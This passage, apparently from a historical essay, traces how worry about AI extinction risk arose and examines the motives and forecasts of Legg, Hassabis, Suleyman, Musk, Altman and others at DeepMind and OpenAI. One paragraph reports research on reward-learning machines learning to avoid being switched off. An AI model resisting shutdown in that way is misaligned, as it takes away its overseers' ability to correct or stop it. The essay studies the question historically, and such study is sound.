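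Brennan's main objection is that the dispute is about facts. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. Whether people worry more about AI or the climate depends on how dangerous they think AI is by comparison, whatever they believe about future people. This goes slightly too far, because the graduate student's views on population ethics did change what he worked on. Still, most people would be alarmed to learn that AI would probably kill them within thirty years, even without a philosophical argument.

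An idea's origins do not settle whether it is true, either. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which scientists still use. The worry about AI also has origins outside transhumanism. Wiener came to it from studying feedback and control, and he was more interested in limiting what people did with machines than in improving the human species.

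The history matters in two narrower ways. It may help show which values people absorbed without examining them, such as the assumption that a galaxy full of digital minds would be good. It may also help show whether people would have believed in the danger regardless of the evidence. If so, their belief is not evidence of the danger, and outsiders should ignore their confidence and examine the argument for themselves.

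The comparison with religion has similar limits. Geraci studied popular books by Kurzweil, Moravec and others, and spent time with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, he described a shared pattern in which people are unhappy with the limits of the body, expect a transformed world, and hope to live in it with something better than a body. He also argued that such promises bring prestige and funding to AI research. The pattern fits the hopeful writers well but the fear of extinction less well, because a Jewish or Christian apocalypse ends with the faithful saved, while Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who warned about it.

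Taillandier's earlier history of transhumanism traces how one branch of the movement went from promising boundless expansion to fearing extinction. A researcher at Bostrom's institute told her and her colleagues that effective altruism was "the continuation of transhumanism in a much wider sense". Another fellow there hoped that longtermism was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult" and that he and his friends were following the evidence.

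### Careers, money and two messages

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues describe how the concern sustains itself. They begin with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online forums, takes a job building language models, and spends her spare time on papers that other forum members recommend. They then examine four activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They conclude that these activities reinforce one another and hold several overlapping groups together as one "epistemic community", meaning people who share both values and ways of deciding what is true.

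A system like this can pass on a true belief as easily as a false one, so its existence doesn't show which kind it is passing on. Physics students also join clubs, read recommended books, and get jobs from people who share their assumptions. The worry about AI safety is that when forecasters say AI is coming soon, career advisers send more people into the field, and those people then write the papers and the next forecasts. The description of the podcast interview *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* calls this a "spiral of reproduced urgency". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* raises a related worry, that researchers who built their own intellectual world to escape academia's drawbacks may also have lost some of its strengths.

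The timing also counts against money as the original cause. Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's still had small budgets in 2015, and most people who worried about AI before then earned nothing by it. Money probably did much to enlarge the field afterwards. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried promised large sums through a grant-maker called the Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November. Ahmed and her colleagues found the community "still going strong" after it lost this donor, its most lavish. It had other donors, however, so this was not a clean test of whether people's interest depended on money.

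The subject could appeal to people's vanity from the start, as Yudkowsky's teenage confidence in himself suggests. Vanity may explain why some people liked having an enormous problem that few others knew about, but it doesn't explain why they chose this one. People who wanted to save the world could have chosen almost any cause. Preventing nuclear war would have been just as heroic and much easier to explain to others.

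Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argued in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023) that effective altruism had always had two messages. She used qualitative evidence from the movement's own material. In her account, newcomers and the public heard about poverty, while the inner circle discussed the transhumanist agenda of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, "hidden in plain sight" from the beginning. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* uses her work to accuse the leaders of planning to recruit people with one cause and move them to another.

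Good evidence supports part of this. William MacAskill said in 2022 that his first book, *Doing Good Better*, differed considerably from the book that would have most accurately represented his and his colleagues' thinking, partly because of the publisher's demands. The founders of Giving What We Can also knew Bostrom well, so they knew about the subject. A reader who joined because of malaria nets had some reason to feel misled.

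The claim that the movement was always devoted to AI is much weaker. Karnofsky co-founded its most important charity evaluator and in 2012 told donors not to fund Yudkowsky's institute, which would have been odd for a member of the core. Taillandier and her colleagues also reject a simple shift from bed nets to AI. They see a continuing struggle between people who want measured results and people who want to gamble on very large ones. "Do the most good" was already vague enough to cover both, and the leaders could exploit that ambiguity. People who believe nobody can predictably influence the distant future can conclude from it that they should fund malaria nets, while people who believe the opposite and think the danger from AI is high can conclude that they should fund AI safety.

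### From "if" to "when"

Cal Newport thinks the communities began with a reasonable question and forgot that it was hypothetical. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he responds to a 2025 interview with Yudkowsky. Newport complains that Yudkowsky explained why superintelligence would be fatal but not how anybody would build it. He compares Yudkowsky to a scientist who spends an hour telling a conference about fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus, when the audience would want to know why he thinks cloning one is possible.

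In Newport's history, rationalists used expected value to justify thinking about unlikely disasters, and rogue AI became one of their favourites. For years they asked what would happen if such a machine were built. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anything seemed possible, and many of them began to ask what would happen when one was built. Newport says they had spent so long on the consequences that they took the chatbot as proof they had been right all along, and saw themselves as "quite literally the potential saviors of humanity".

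The dates don't fit this explanation very well. In 1993 Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and in 1998 Yudkowsky was predicting an imminent Singularity, so some people were asking when it would happen long before useful chatbots existed. The median respondent to LessWrong's 2011 survey expected the Singularity in 2080. By 2016 Karnofsky thought there was a real chance of transformative AI within twenty years.

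Expectations moved sharply in 2022, but much of the change came before ChatGPT. In April, Yudkowsky announced that humanity was very likely to lose and should try to do so with dignity. In August, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because recent systems had surprised her, though her forecast still had a wide range. Newport may be right about the confident tone he met in California, and excitement may well have affected people's judgement. But *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he was arguing with, is about what would happen if superintelligence were built, whenever that might be.

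A safety researcher named Steven, who agrees with Newport that language models are not part of the path to superintelligence, replied under the post that this was no reason to stop discussing superintelligence. He argued that people plan pensions and roads twenty years ahead, and that they move a heater away from the curtains without proof that it will start a fire. Human brains work by some process, he wrote, and engineers might one day copy it and run it faster. He considered twenty years a long time in AI and put the chance of superintelligence within that time at about 50%. On the dinosaur comparison, he wrote that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars to clone one, and some of the field's founders thought it might kill everyone, then people should certainly be giving talks about fences.

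Another reader was less convinced, pointing out that many people in the 2010s had expected self-driving cars to take over within a decade, and that forecasts keep putting fusion power fifteen years away. A brain may be purely physical and still be extremely hard to reproduce. Both men can be right, because a possibility can be serious enough to need attention even when forecasts about it are too uncertain to trust.

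Newport was still arguing in 2026 that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, and that talk of AI improving itself is an old trope that lets people avoid the technical details. One reader answered that the best systems scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning without language, in early 2026 and had completely solved it by September. Another replied that such tests measure narrow knowledge rather than raw intelligence. The rapid gains the first reader described, if real, would be hard to reconcile with Newport's earlier post, which claimed that progress was stalling. But they would not show that superintelligence is close, because a system can master one test and still be far from surpassing people at everything.

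### The record of prediction

Dylan Matthews, who worried in 2015 that AI was leading effective altruism astray, wrote in 2026 that he had been extremely, obviously wrong. He had assumed that if the danger were serious, computer scientists and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now has much more trust in the people who predicted transformative AI, and cites the forecasts for 2025 that Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024. These were very accurate, and their main mistake was to underestimate how much AI companies would earn. Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, so he belongs to the community he is praising, and he picked two of its best forecasters after seeing the results.

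Rationalists can point to other successes. Some were buying supplies and warning friends about COVID-19 in February 2020, when many officials were still reassuring the public. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects slower change, estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky's estimate was closer, though both men had thought it unlikely.

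Their failures are just as easy to find. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, collected several of Yudkowsky's in a 2022 essay, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team could build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. He was in his early twenties or younger, and has since disowned much of what he wrote then. But in his later debate with Hanson, he also gave little indication that the leading systems would be neural networks trained at enormous expense by large companies. In 2022 effective altruists who specialised in unlikely disasters failed to anticipate that one of their biggest donors was committing fraud.

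People who took the subject up early made at least two claims, that AI would become extremely powerful and that it would then be very hard to control. Events have given the first a good deal of support. Nobody has yet been able to test the second properly, because it concerns machines more capable than any that exist. Even a good record of predicting AI progress would therefore be weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, including whether it would cause extinction.

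Being early is also weak evidence because people who readily take up strange ideas, as these communities say they do, will be early to false ones as well as true ones. Many of those who worried about AI in 2002 worried at least as much about self-replicating nanotechnology, a danger that has not materialised so far, and few people now remember them for it. Hinton's conversion is better evidence in this respect, since he spent decades unconvinced and had strong professional reasons to stay that way. It is still only one man's judgement, and many researchers who know the field as well as he does have looked at the same systems and disagreed.

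## DeepMind: what its founders believed in 2010

The AI researcher Shane Legg ended his 2008 doctoral thesis with a warning about superintelligence, which did not yet worry the much older Geoffrey Hinton. Two years later, Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. His early writing makes his beliefs fairly clear, and it dates from before he had a company to promote. Hassabis and Suleyman left much less writing from those years, and the case that they were also worried depends mostly on what they have said since.

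### Legg's thesis

Legg trained in mathematics in New Zealand and worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, before he went back to university in 2003. His supervisor in Switzerland, Marcus Hutter, had devised AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every explanation of its surroundings that a computer program could express, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI because it would need unlimited computing power, but Hutter could prove things about how it would behave.

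Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, used this theory to define a measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the machine, μ is an environment it might face, and V is the total reward it can expect to earn there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe therefore has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, so a machine scores well by succeeding at many different tasks, especially the simple ones.

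The formula takes the rewards as given, whether the goals behind them are good or bad, so a machine with no morals could score very highly. Legg came close to saying this at the end of the thesis, where he wrote that power is neither good nor evil in itself but "amplifies intention", and that a superintelligent machine would have nearly absolute power.

In the last chapter he argued that such machines might arrive fairly soon. He estimated that the human cortex performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, which fell between Moravec's and Bostrom's figures for the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 could manage 10¹⁵. Even if his estimate was a hundred times too low, he expected a fast enough computer within about ten years. He argued that nobody could rule out someone finding the right program, and that people should prepare because so much was at stake. He thought that waiting until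 the machines seemed close would leave too little time, since even racial equality had taken centuries of debate.

Legg spent about two pages on the danger itself. He mentioned "some kind of a nightmare scenario" but did not explain how it would come about. He quoted I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion, ending the quotation just before Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to control. For more, he referred readers to the Singularity Institute, which he called perhaps the premier organisation in the field, though he noted that none of Yudkowsky's writing had yet appeared in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal.

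These two pages are good evidence that Legg took the risk seriously. His computer science thesis did not need them, and he described the subject of superintelligent machines as "almost taboo" among researchers. The Singularity Institute, which he had praised, gave him a $10,000 prize through its Canadian branch after he finished his doctorate, according to The Lecture List, a calendar of public talks. Money is unlikely to have been his motive, since an ambitious young academic could have found easier ways to earn $10,000.

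### His forecasts and his plan

On 31 October 2009 Legg spoke about superintelligence to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. David Wood, who reported on the meeting, thought the climax was the last of 43 slides, "A vision of the early 2020's: the Halloween Scenario", and took it seriously enough to write a post about it, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009).

Legg also reviewed his predictions on his blog every year. In his December post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as his mean estimate, with a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036. The post is also evidence of how small his circle was. David McFadzean, who had played the guard in the AI-box game and lost to Yudkowsky, drew a graph of the forecast, and Carl Shulman, who later impressed Holden Karnofsky, left the first comment.

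Legg kept the forecast unchanged at the end of 2011 and added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language abilities, nearly all of them learned. In 2019 LessWrong readers could name separate programs with each ability but none that combined them. DeepMind's Gato came fairly close in 2022, using one neural network to play games, chat and control a robot arm.

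In another blog post from 2009, Legg wrote that the Singularity Institute seemed to believe that only one carefully coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could produce a safe AGI. He thought that betting on a single project like this "spells almost certain failure". He wanted the institute to act more like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping any that stalled, while it developed general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team made serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making its design as safe as possible.

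This is probably the best guide to why someone who feared AGI would start a company to build it. The plan depends on people recognising serious progress when it comes, and on the leading team being free to slow down then, which it may not be if it has close rivals.

### The interview of 2011

In a 2011 email interview for LessWrong, Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, provided no catastrophe halted progress. The 2028 date matches the one on his blog, but he now allowed for a later arrival.

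The interviewer also asked how likely human extinction was as a result of badly done AI. Legg thought people would probably die out eventually, with technology playing some part. He put the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The question assumed that somebody had already built the AI badly, so his overall estimate must have been lower unless he thought bad AI was certain to be built. People often leave out this condition and repeat the figures as his overall odds of extinction.

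He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered disease, but his other answers differed from Yudkowsky's. He expected the people who built the first human-level machine to scale it up themselves before it began improving itself. After that, he thought progress might be very fast, or might stop because extra computing power added too little intelligence. He thought theorists could settle some safety questions in advance, but that most safety work would be shaky until researchers knew how a real AGI would function.

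Legg said there was too little awareness of the danger, but he also feared that greater awareness could lead large companies or governments to start an arms race. He thought they might be secretly panicking by the time mainstream researchers began to worry.

He had a stake by then, because DeepMind was a year old and some of its investors knew LessWrong's writers. But his answers agree with what he had written before the company existed, and a figure as high as 50% would have put off most investors. In 2023, when AGI had become fashionable, he still gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

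### Hassabis and Suleyman

Hassabis was a chess prodigy who designed video games before he took a doctorate in neuroscience. He met Legg at University College London, where both were researchers. They both spoke at the Singularity Summit in August 2010, where Hassabis discussed how knowledge of the brain could help people build AGI. The talk shows that he took AGI seriously and was happy to say so in front of people who feared it, but not that he shared their fear.

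There is little else from him before 2014, partly because DeepMind avoided publicity. Outsiders knew so little about the company that one LessWrong reader thought it was starting with AI for social games. After Google bought DeepMind, another reader asked Legg for a second interview, and he answered that they were not doing any media.

Hassabis has since said that he and his co-founders planned for success, and so thought about safety, from the beginning. Sebastian Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), gives the fullest version of his account. It draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. A biographer can check a subject's memory against other people's, but most of those people now know how the story turned out, which may affect what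 they remember.

Suleyman came from charity work and conflict resolution. He has recalled that DeepMind's original business plan promised to build AGI safely and ethically, though a dated copy of the plan would be better evidence than his memory. In 2015, soon after DeepMind's sale to Google, he complained in London that existential risk had become a distraction from the real questions of ethics and safety. *Book review*, a LessWrong essay on Mallaby's biography, describes him as consistently focused on medium to large risks from AI, and as the founder who pressed Google hardest for an ethics and safety board. He seems to have wanted strong safeguards without sharing Legg's main fear, which was extinction.

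### Raising money from worried people

Hassabis and Legg went to the 2010 Summit hoping to meet Peter Thiel. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Yudkowsky introduced them to him at a party in Thiel's house. Hassabis had found out that Thiel played chess, so he talked about why the balance between the bishop and the knight makes the game interesting instead of pitching his company. Thiel invited him back the next day to talk business, and Thiel's firm became DeepMind's first major investor.

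Jaan Tallinn, another of the Singularity Institute's donors, also invested. He had made money from the sale of Skype to eBay in 2005. He has since said that he invests in AI companies to have a voice on safety and to take the place of investors who care less about it. If he invested in DeepMind for the same reason, he did so because he was afraid of what it was trying to build. Elon Musk, who feared what would happen if Google controlled AI, bought shares too.

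The company's other early problem was that hardly anyone with money believed in AGI. A warning that the product might kill everyone would have made the proposal seem even stranger to an ordinary investor in 2010. But those who already believed in AGI had often heard about it from Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Kurzweil, and many had heard about the danger at the same time, so a co-founder who had written about the risk was probably an advantage with them. The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026), a sceptical review of Mallaby's book, describes Hassabis using the network around Thiel, Musk and Google's Larry Page to fund his company.

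This makes anything he or Suleyman may have told Thiel or Tallinn about safety weaker evidence of what they believed. It barely affects the evidence about Legg, whose warnings came before the fundraising. Thiel was also interested in AGI for reasons other than safety. His firm invested in Vicarious, another company that hoped to build human-level AI, whose founder had also spoken at a Summit.

### The conditions of the sale

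Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a price that newspapers put at between $400 million and $650 million. The founders asked for two unusual conditions: that Google not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and that an independent board oversee any AGI. According to the New York Times, Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders more money to sell to Facebook but would not accept the conditions.

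Giving up money for a safety board is the clearest sacrifice in DeepMind's history. But the company had other reasons to choose Google, which also offered enormous computing power and let it stay in London, and Page was fascinated by AGI. Hassabis might have preferred Google even without a board. Google gave up very little by accepting the conditions in 2014, when AGI seemed decades away to nearly everyone there.

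In 2019 the Economist's sister magazine 1843 reported that DeepMind and Google had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement", which gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology whenever it was created. This was much stronger than a promise to consult experts. But the companies never published the agreement or the board's membership, so outsiders could not tell whether it was working.

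By most accounts the board met once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk was a member, and within months he helped found a competitor, OpenAI. Google did not revive the board after that, which is a sign of its lack of interest. But the idea also had a practical weakness, because a board that included some of the few people rich and informed enough to challenge Google was likely to include its future rivals.

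From 2016, a panel of outside reviewers oversaw DeepMind's health business and criticised the company in public reports. In 2018 Google announced that it would take over the business, and the panel ended. The panel did not deal with superintelligence, but it was the most independent oversight DeepMind ever had.

### The attempts to leave

The founders spent years trying to get legal independence from Google. At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, they told employees about a plan to separate. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had wanted a structure like a non-profit's, without shareholders, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. Google would have remained a funder. DeepMind's leaders told staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

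The structure DeepMind's founders asked for is better evidence of concern about safety than their wish for independence, since any founder who has sold his company may want it back. A company without shareholders would have made it difficult for them to get rich from AGI, though it would have left them with a great deal of power over it.

They were negotiating from a weak position. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with the biographer, reports that Hassabis secretly set up a hedge fund inside DeepMind to compete with Jim Simons, one of the most successful investors in history. Profits like his could have made DeepMind less dependent on Google. After the talks failed, a review council made up mostly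 of senior Google executives oversaw DeepMind's work.

Suleyman had left DeepMind by then. He moved to Google in 2019, left in 2022 to start his own AI company, and later took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI.

### After ChatGPT

A sceptic would conclude from this history that the safeguards never constrained anyone. The board meant to control AGI met once, and the independent company never existed. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. The founders had given up a larger payout partly to keep their work out of military use, so this was a serious retreat from what they had asked for in 2014.

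DeepMind also joined the race that Legg had worried about in 2011. *Book review* quotes Hassabis telling Mallaby, five months after ChatGPT's release, that this was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge. He assigned researchers to small "strike teams", a method he had learned in the games industry, and had them work on shared code for a specific product. Google's Gemini models overtook OpenAI's on benchmarks within two and a half years, according to TBPN Digest.

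The sceptic is right about the institutions, but sincere founders can still create institutions that fail. Legg's interest in safety also produced research that does not depend on any board. In 2016 Laurent Orseau, whom Legg had thanked in his thesis and who now worked at DeepMind, wrote a paper with Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute about machines that people need to switch off. A machine that learns from rewards may learn to avoid being switched off, because it receives no reward while it is off. Orseau and Armstrong proved that some common learning methods do not produce this behaviour, or need only small changes to prevent it. Few investors would read such a paper, so a company that used safety only to impress them would have had little use for it.

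DeepMind's restraint in 2022 is also evidence of sincerity. That September it described Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow rules and support its answers with evidence, but did not release it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later and became the best-known AI company. But Google also had commercial reasons for caution, since a chatbot could damage its reputation by making things up or, if it worked well, draw visitors away from its search engine.

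Hassabis has given mixed assessments of how AI has developed. In 2025 he told the Guardian that if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer while researchers used it on problems such as cancer. The same year he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the risk of catastrophe was certainly not zero and probably not negligible. He proposed an international research centre for the last steps towards AGI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and he has since supported slowing development. According to TBPN Digest, he told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward. He was more positive in June 2026, telling an interviewer at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) who asked what had gone according to plan since 2010 that the broad arcs had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps".

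He justifies staying in the race by arguing that a laboratory without leading models would have no influence over how others build theirs. That may be true, but it would justify almost anything that keeps DeepMind ahead. Legg's 2009 plan at least included a point at which the leading team would turn to safety. In April 2025, Legg and his colleagues published a long paper on how to make AGI safe, in which they wrote that it could plausibly arrive by 2030. Google released a more capable version of Gemini the following month.

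## OpenAI: what its founders wrote in public and in private

Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind and joined its ethics board before he helped Sam Altman found OpenAI as a rival in December 2015. Because Musk later sued Altman, messages that OpenAI's founders wrote to one another at the time are now public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on LessWrong, combines messages from the court case with others that OpenAI released in its defence. Both sides had reasons to pick messages that helped them, and one reader suspects that the founders had their frankest discussions about power by phone.

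### Musk before OpenAI

Musk and Demis Hassabis discussed superintelligence soon after they met in 2012. Musk was building rockets partly so that people could survive on Mars if civilisation collapsed on Earth, and Hassabis pointed out that AI could follow them there. Maureen Dowd wrote in Vanity Fair in 2017 that Musk raised the danger first, but Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Hassabis did, and that Musk fell silent for almost a minute. If Isaacson is right, Hassabis was warning a future investor about his own product two years before Google bought DeepMind. Both writers relied on what people remembered years later.

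Musk began to warn the public about AI in 2014. In June he told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, not to earn a return. In August he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI people were "summoning the demon", and that governments should probably oversee it. These warnings did not obviously help his businesses. Tesla was about to sell cars that could partly steer themselves, so it had little to gain from public fear of AI. The warnings did bring Musk a lot of attention, which he enjoys.

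In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people who worried about superintelligence. The physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others had founded the institute, a non-profit, the year before. The organizers kept journalists out so that the researchers could speak freely. Musk, Hassabis, Bostrom and Stuart Russell attended. The open letter that GiveWell's staff later found telling came out of this meeting, and a few days after its release Musk pledged $10 million to the institute for safety research. That July the institute divided about $7 million among 37 research teams.

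The gift is fairly good evidence that Musk thought the problem was real. It was a small sacrifice, less than a thousandth of his fortune, but he got no ownership stake in return, and most of the recipients were academics who would owe him nothing.

### Altman's posts of 2015

Altman was running the startup investor Y Combinator when he published *Machine intelligence, part 1* in February 2015. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen, but much less likely to kill everyone.

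Altman made the same argument about goals that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had already made, using the example that people wash bacteria off their hands without any ill will toward the bacteria. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. He added that he had learned in Stanford's AI laboratory that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. He conceded that in forty years researchers had made little progress on the hardest parts of intelligence, such as learning and creativity, and that superhuman AI was probably still far away. But he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to ignore the danger for that reason.

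In a second post a few days later, Altman asked governments to regulate the technology. He wanted a new American agency to watch for groups making rapid progress, and he wanted companies to show the agency periodically what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, developers might have to work on computers with no outside connection, get a person's approval for each round of the software's self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. He wanted the first superhuman machine to be unable to harm humanity and to watch for other such machines without acting against them, but he admitted that nobody knew how to build in rules like these. He also wanted governments to fund groups that complied, and said that ideally regulation would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good ones.

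Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts, and three of them link him directly to the communities that had worried about AI for years: Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser (who was still running MIRI), and Dario Amodei, whom he thanked "especially". So by early 2015 Altman knew the argument and had discussed it with people who took it seriously.

The posts are strong evidence that Altman believed what he wrote, because he published them almost ten months before OpenAI launched. He may already have had a lab in mind, since he proposed one to Musk three months later. A founder who expected to be one of the good guys would have liked rules that sped them up. But most of his proposals would have burdened any serious AI company, including his own.

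In early June, Altman told an audience at a conference run by Airbnb that AI would probably end the world, but that people would build some "great companies" first. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) also quotes him saying that if he were Barack Obama he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research. Galef, who worked for the Future of Life Institute, noted that this was about ten thousand times the size of the institute's own grant programme. The remark about great companies sounds like a joke, though people often repeat it as proof of cynicism. If Altman had wanted to please a room full of software engineers, he could have said something more agreeable about the future. But he was no longer an outsider, because he had written to Musk about starting an AI project less than two weeks earlier.

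### The founding emails

On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for somebody other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start "a Manhattan Project for AI". A non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the staff would earn what they might at a successful startup. He thought this would attract many of the fifty or so best people in the field.

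In a few lines, Altman expressed fear of AI, fear of Google and ambition, and made a recruiting pitch. He asked whether people could stop AI, presumably because part of him wanted them to. He did not explain why Google would be a worse owner, and Musk did not need him to.

Altman sent Musk the details of the plan on 24 June. The project would try to create the first general AI and use it to give power to individuals, which he thought was the safest version of the future, and "safety should be a first-class requirement". He proposed that five people govern it: Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar of eBay, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. Altman also had a letter on regulation ready, but wanted to wait until the laboratory was under way, when he expected more people to support it. Musk answered, "Agree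 on all".

In November Altman promised a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Most of the other messages that autumn are about hiring. Greg Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, wanted the announcement to appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. He told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent, and that the press would mostly quote its opening.

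The opening the founders drafted says that AI should benefit everyone and that no small group should control it, but it does not mention extinction. If they had thought fear was the best way to promote OpenAI to the public, they would probably have mentioned extinction in the paragraph they expected every newspaper to print.

They seem to have used it more in private. Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for the New Yorker with Ronan Farrow, says in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that the researchers most able to build advanced AI were among the most frightened of it. Many people he interviewed said Altman had to tell these researchers that he was as scared as they were. Farrow adds that being "the good guys" helped OpenAI hire people Google could pay more. This is the most plausible version of the charge that the founders talked about risk to attract recruits, but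 it holds only because many of the recruits were already afraid.

The founders' promise of openness was also partly about hiring. In January 2016 Musk forwarded an email from someone who thought that giving away AI research was dangerous, with a link to an essay by Scott Alexander. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, accurately summarised the worry that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, and progress comes in a sudden jump, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous developer with the most computers. He replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said that "open" meant everyone should share the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing it was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup". Two months later Brockman drafted an answer for Wired magazine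 that made the same reservation, so the founders were not keeping it entirely private.

In his own emails, Musk wrote much more about Google than about machines. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He told Brockman to pay whatever it took to hire the best people.

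### The fight over control

By the summer of 2017 Sutskever thought that OpenAI needed far more money. He told Musk in July that the old idea of neural networks had been right all along and had only lacked fast enough computers. He estimated that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI, and that finding the right algorithm would take another two to four years. He wanted OpenAI to increase its specialised chips for training neural networks from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible, and guessed that AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. Brockman wrote the same month that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and later a government project.

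They then argued about who would run the company. Musk wanted more than half the shares and wrote on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though it would change quickly. He planned to appoint four directors, and the other founders would hold three seats. If the board grew to sixteen, his share of the votes would fall to

4 / 16 = 25%

which he called his minimum comfort level. Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between the two sides, had reported in August that Brockman and Sutskever had one firm condition. They wanted an unbreakable agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI.

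On 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to absolute control over AGI. He had said he didn't want it, they wrote, but he had shown during the negotiation that control was extremely important to him. They wrote that OpenAI existed "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that if they were worried Hassabis might create one, they should not build a structure that let Musk do the same. They told Altman they could not fully trust him because they did not understand what he wanted. They said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

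They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of making money within two or three years influence them, and for being too satisfied with their shares to fight over control. This is probably the most convincing passage in the correspondence, because it damaged their position with two people they badly wanted to keep.

Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying a non-profit. The next morning Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. He had a financial reason to support it. He told Zilis that Karnofsky, who had joined the board with Open Philanthropy's grant, might give more if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. He also complained to her that the other two had been childish.

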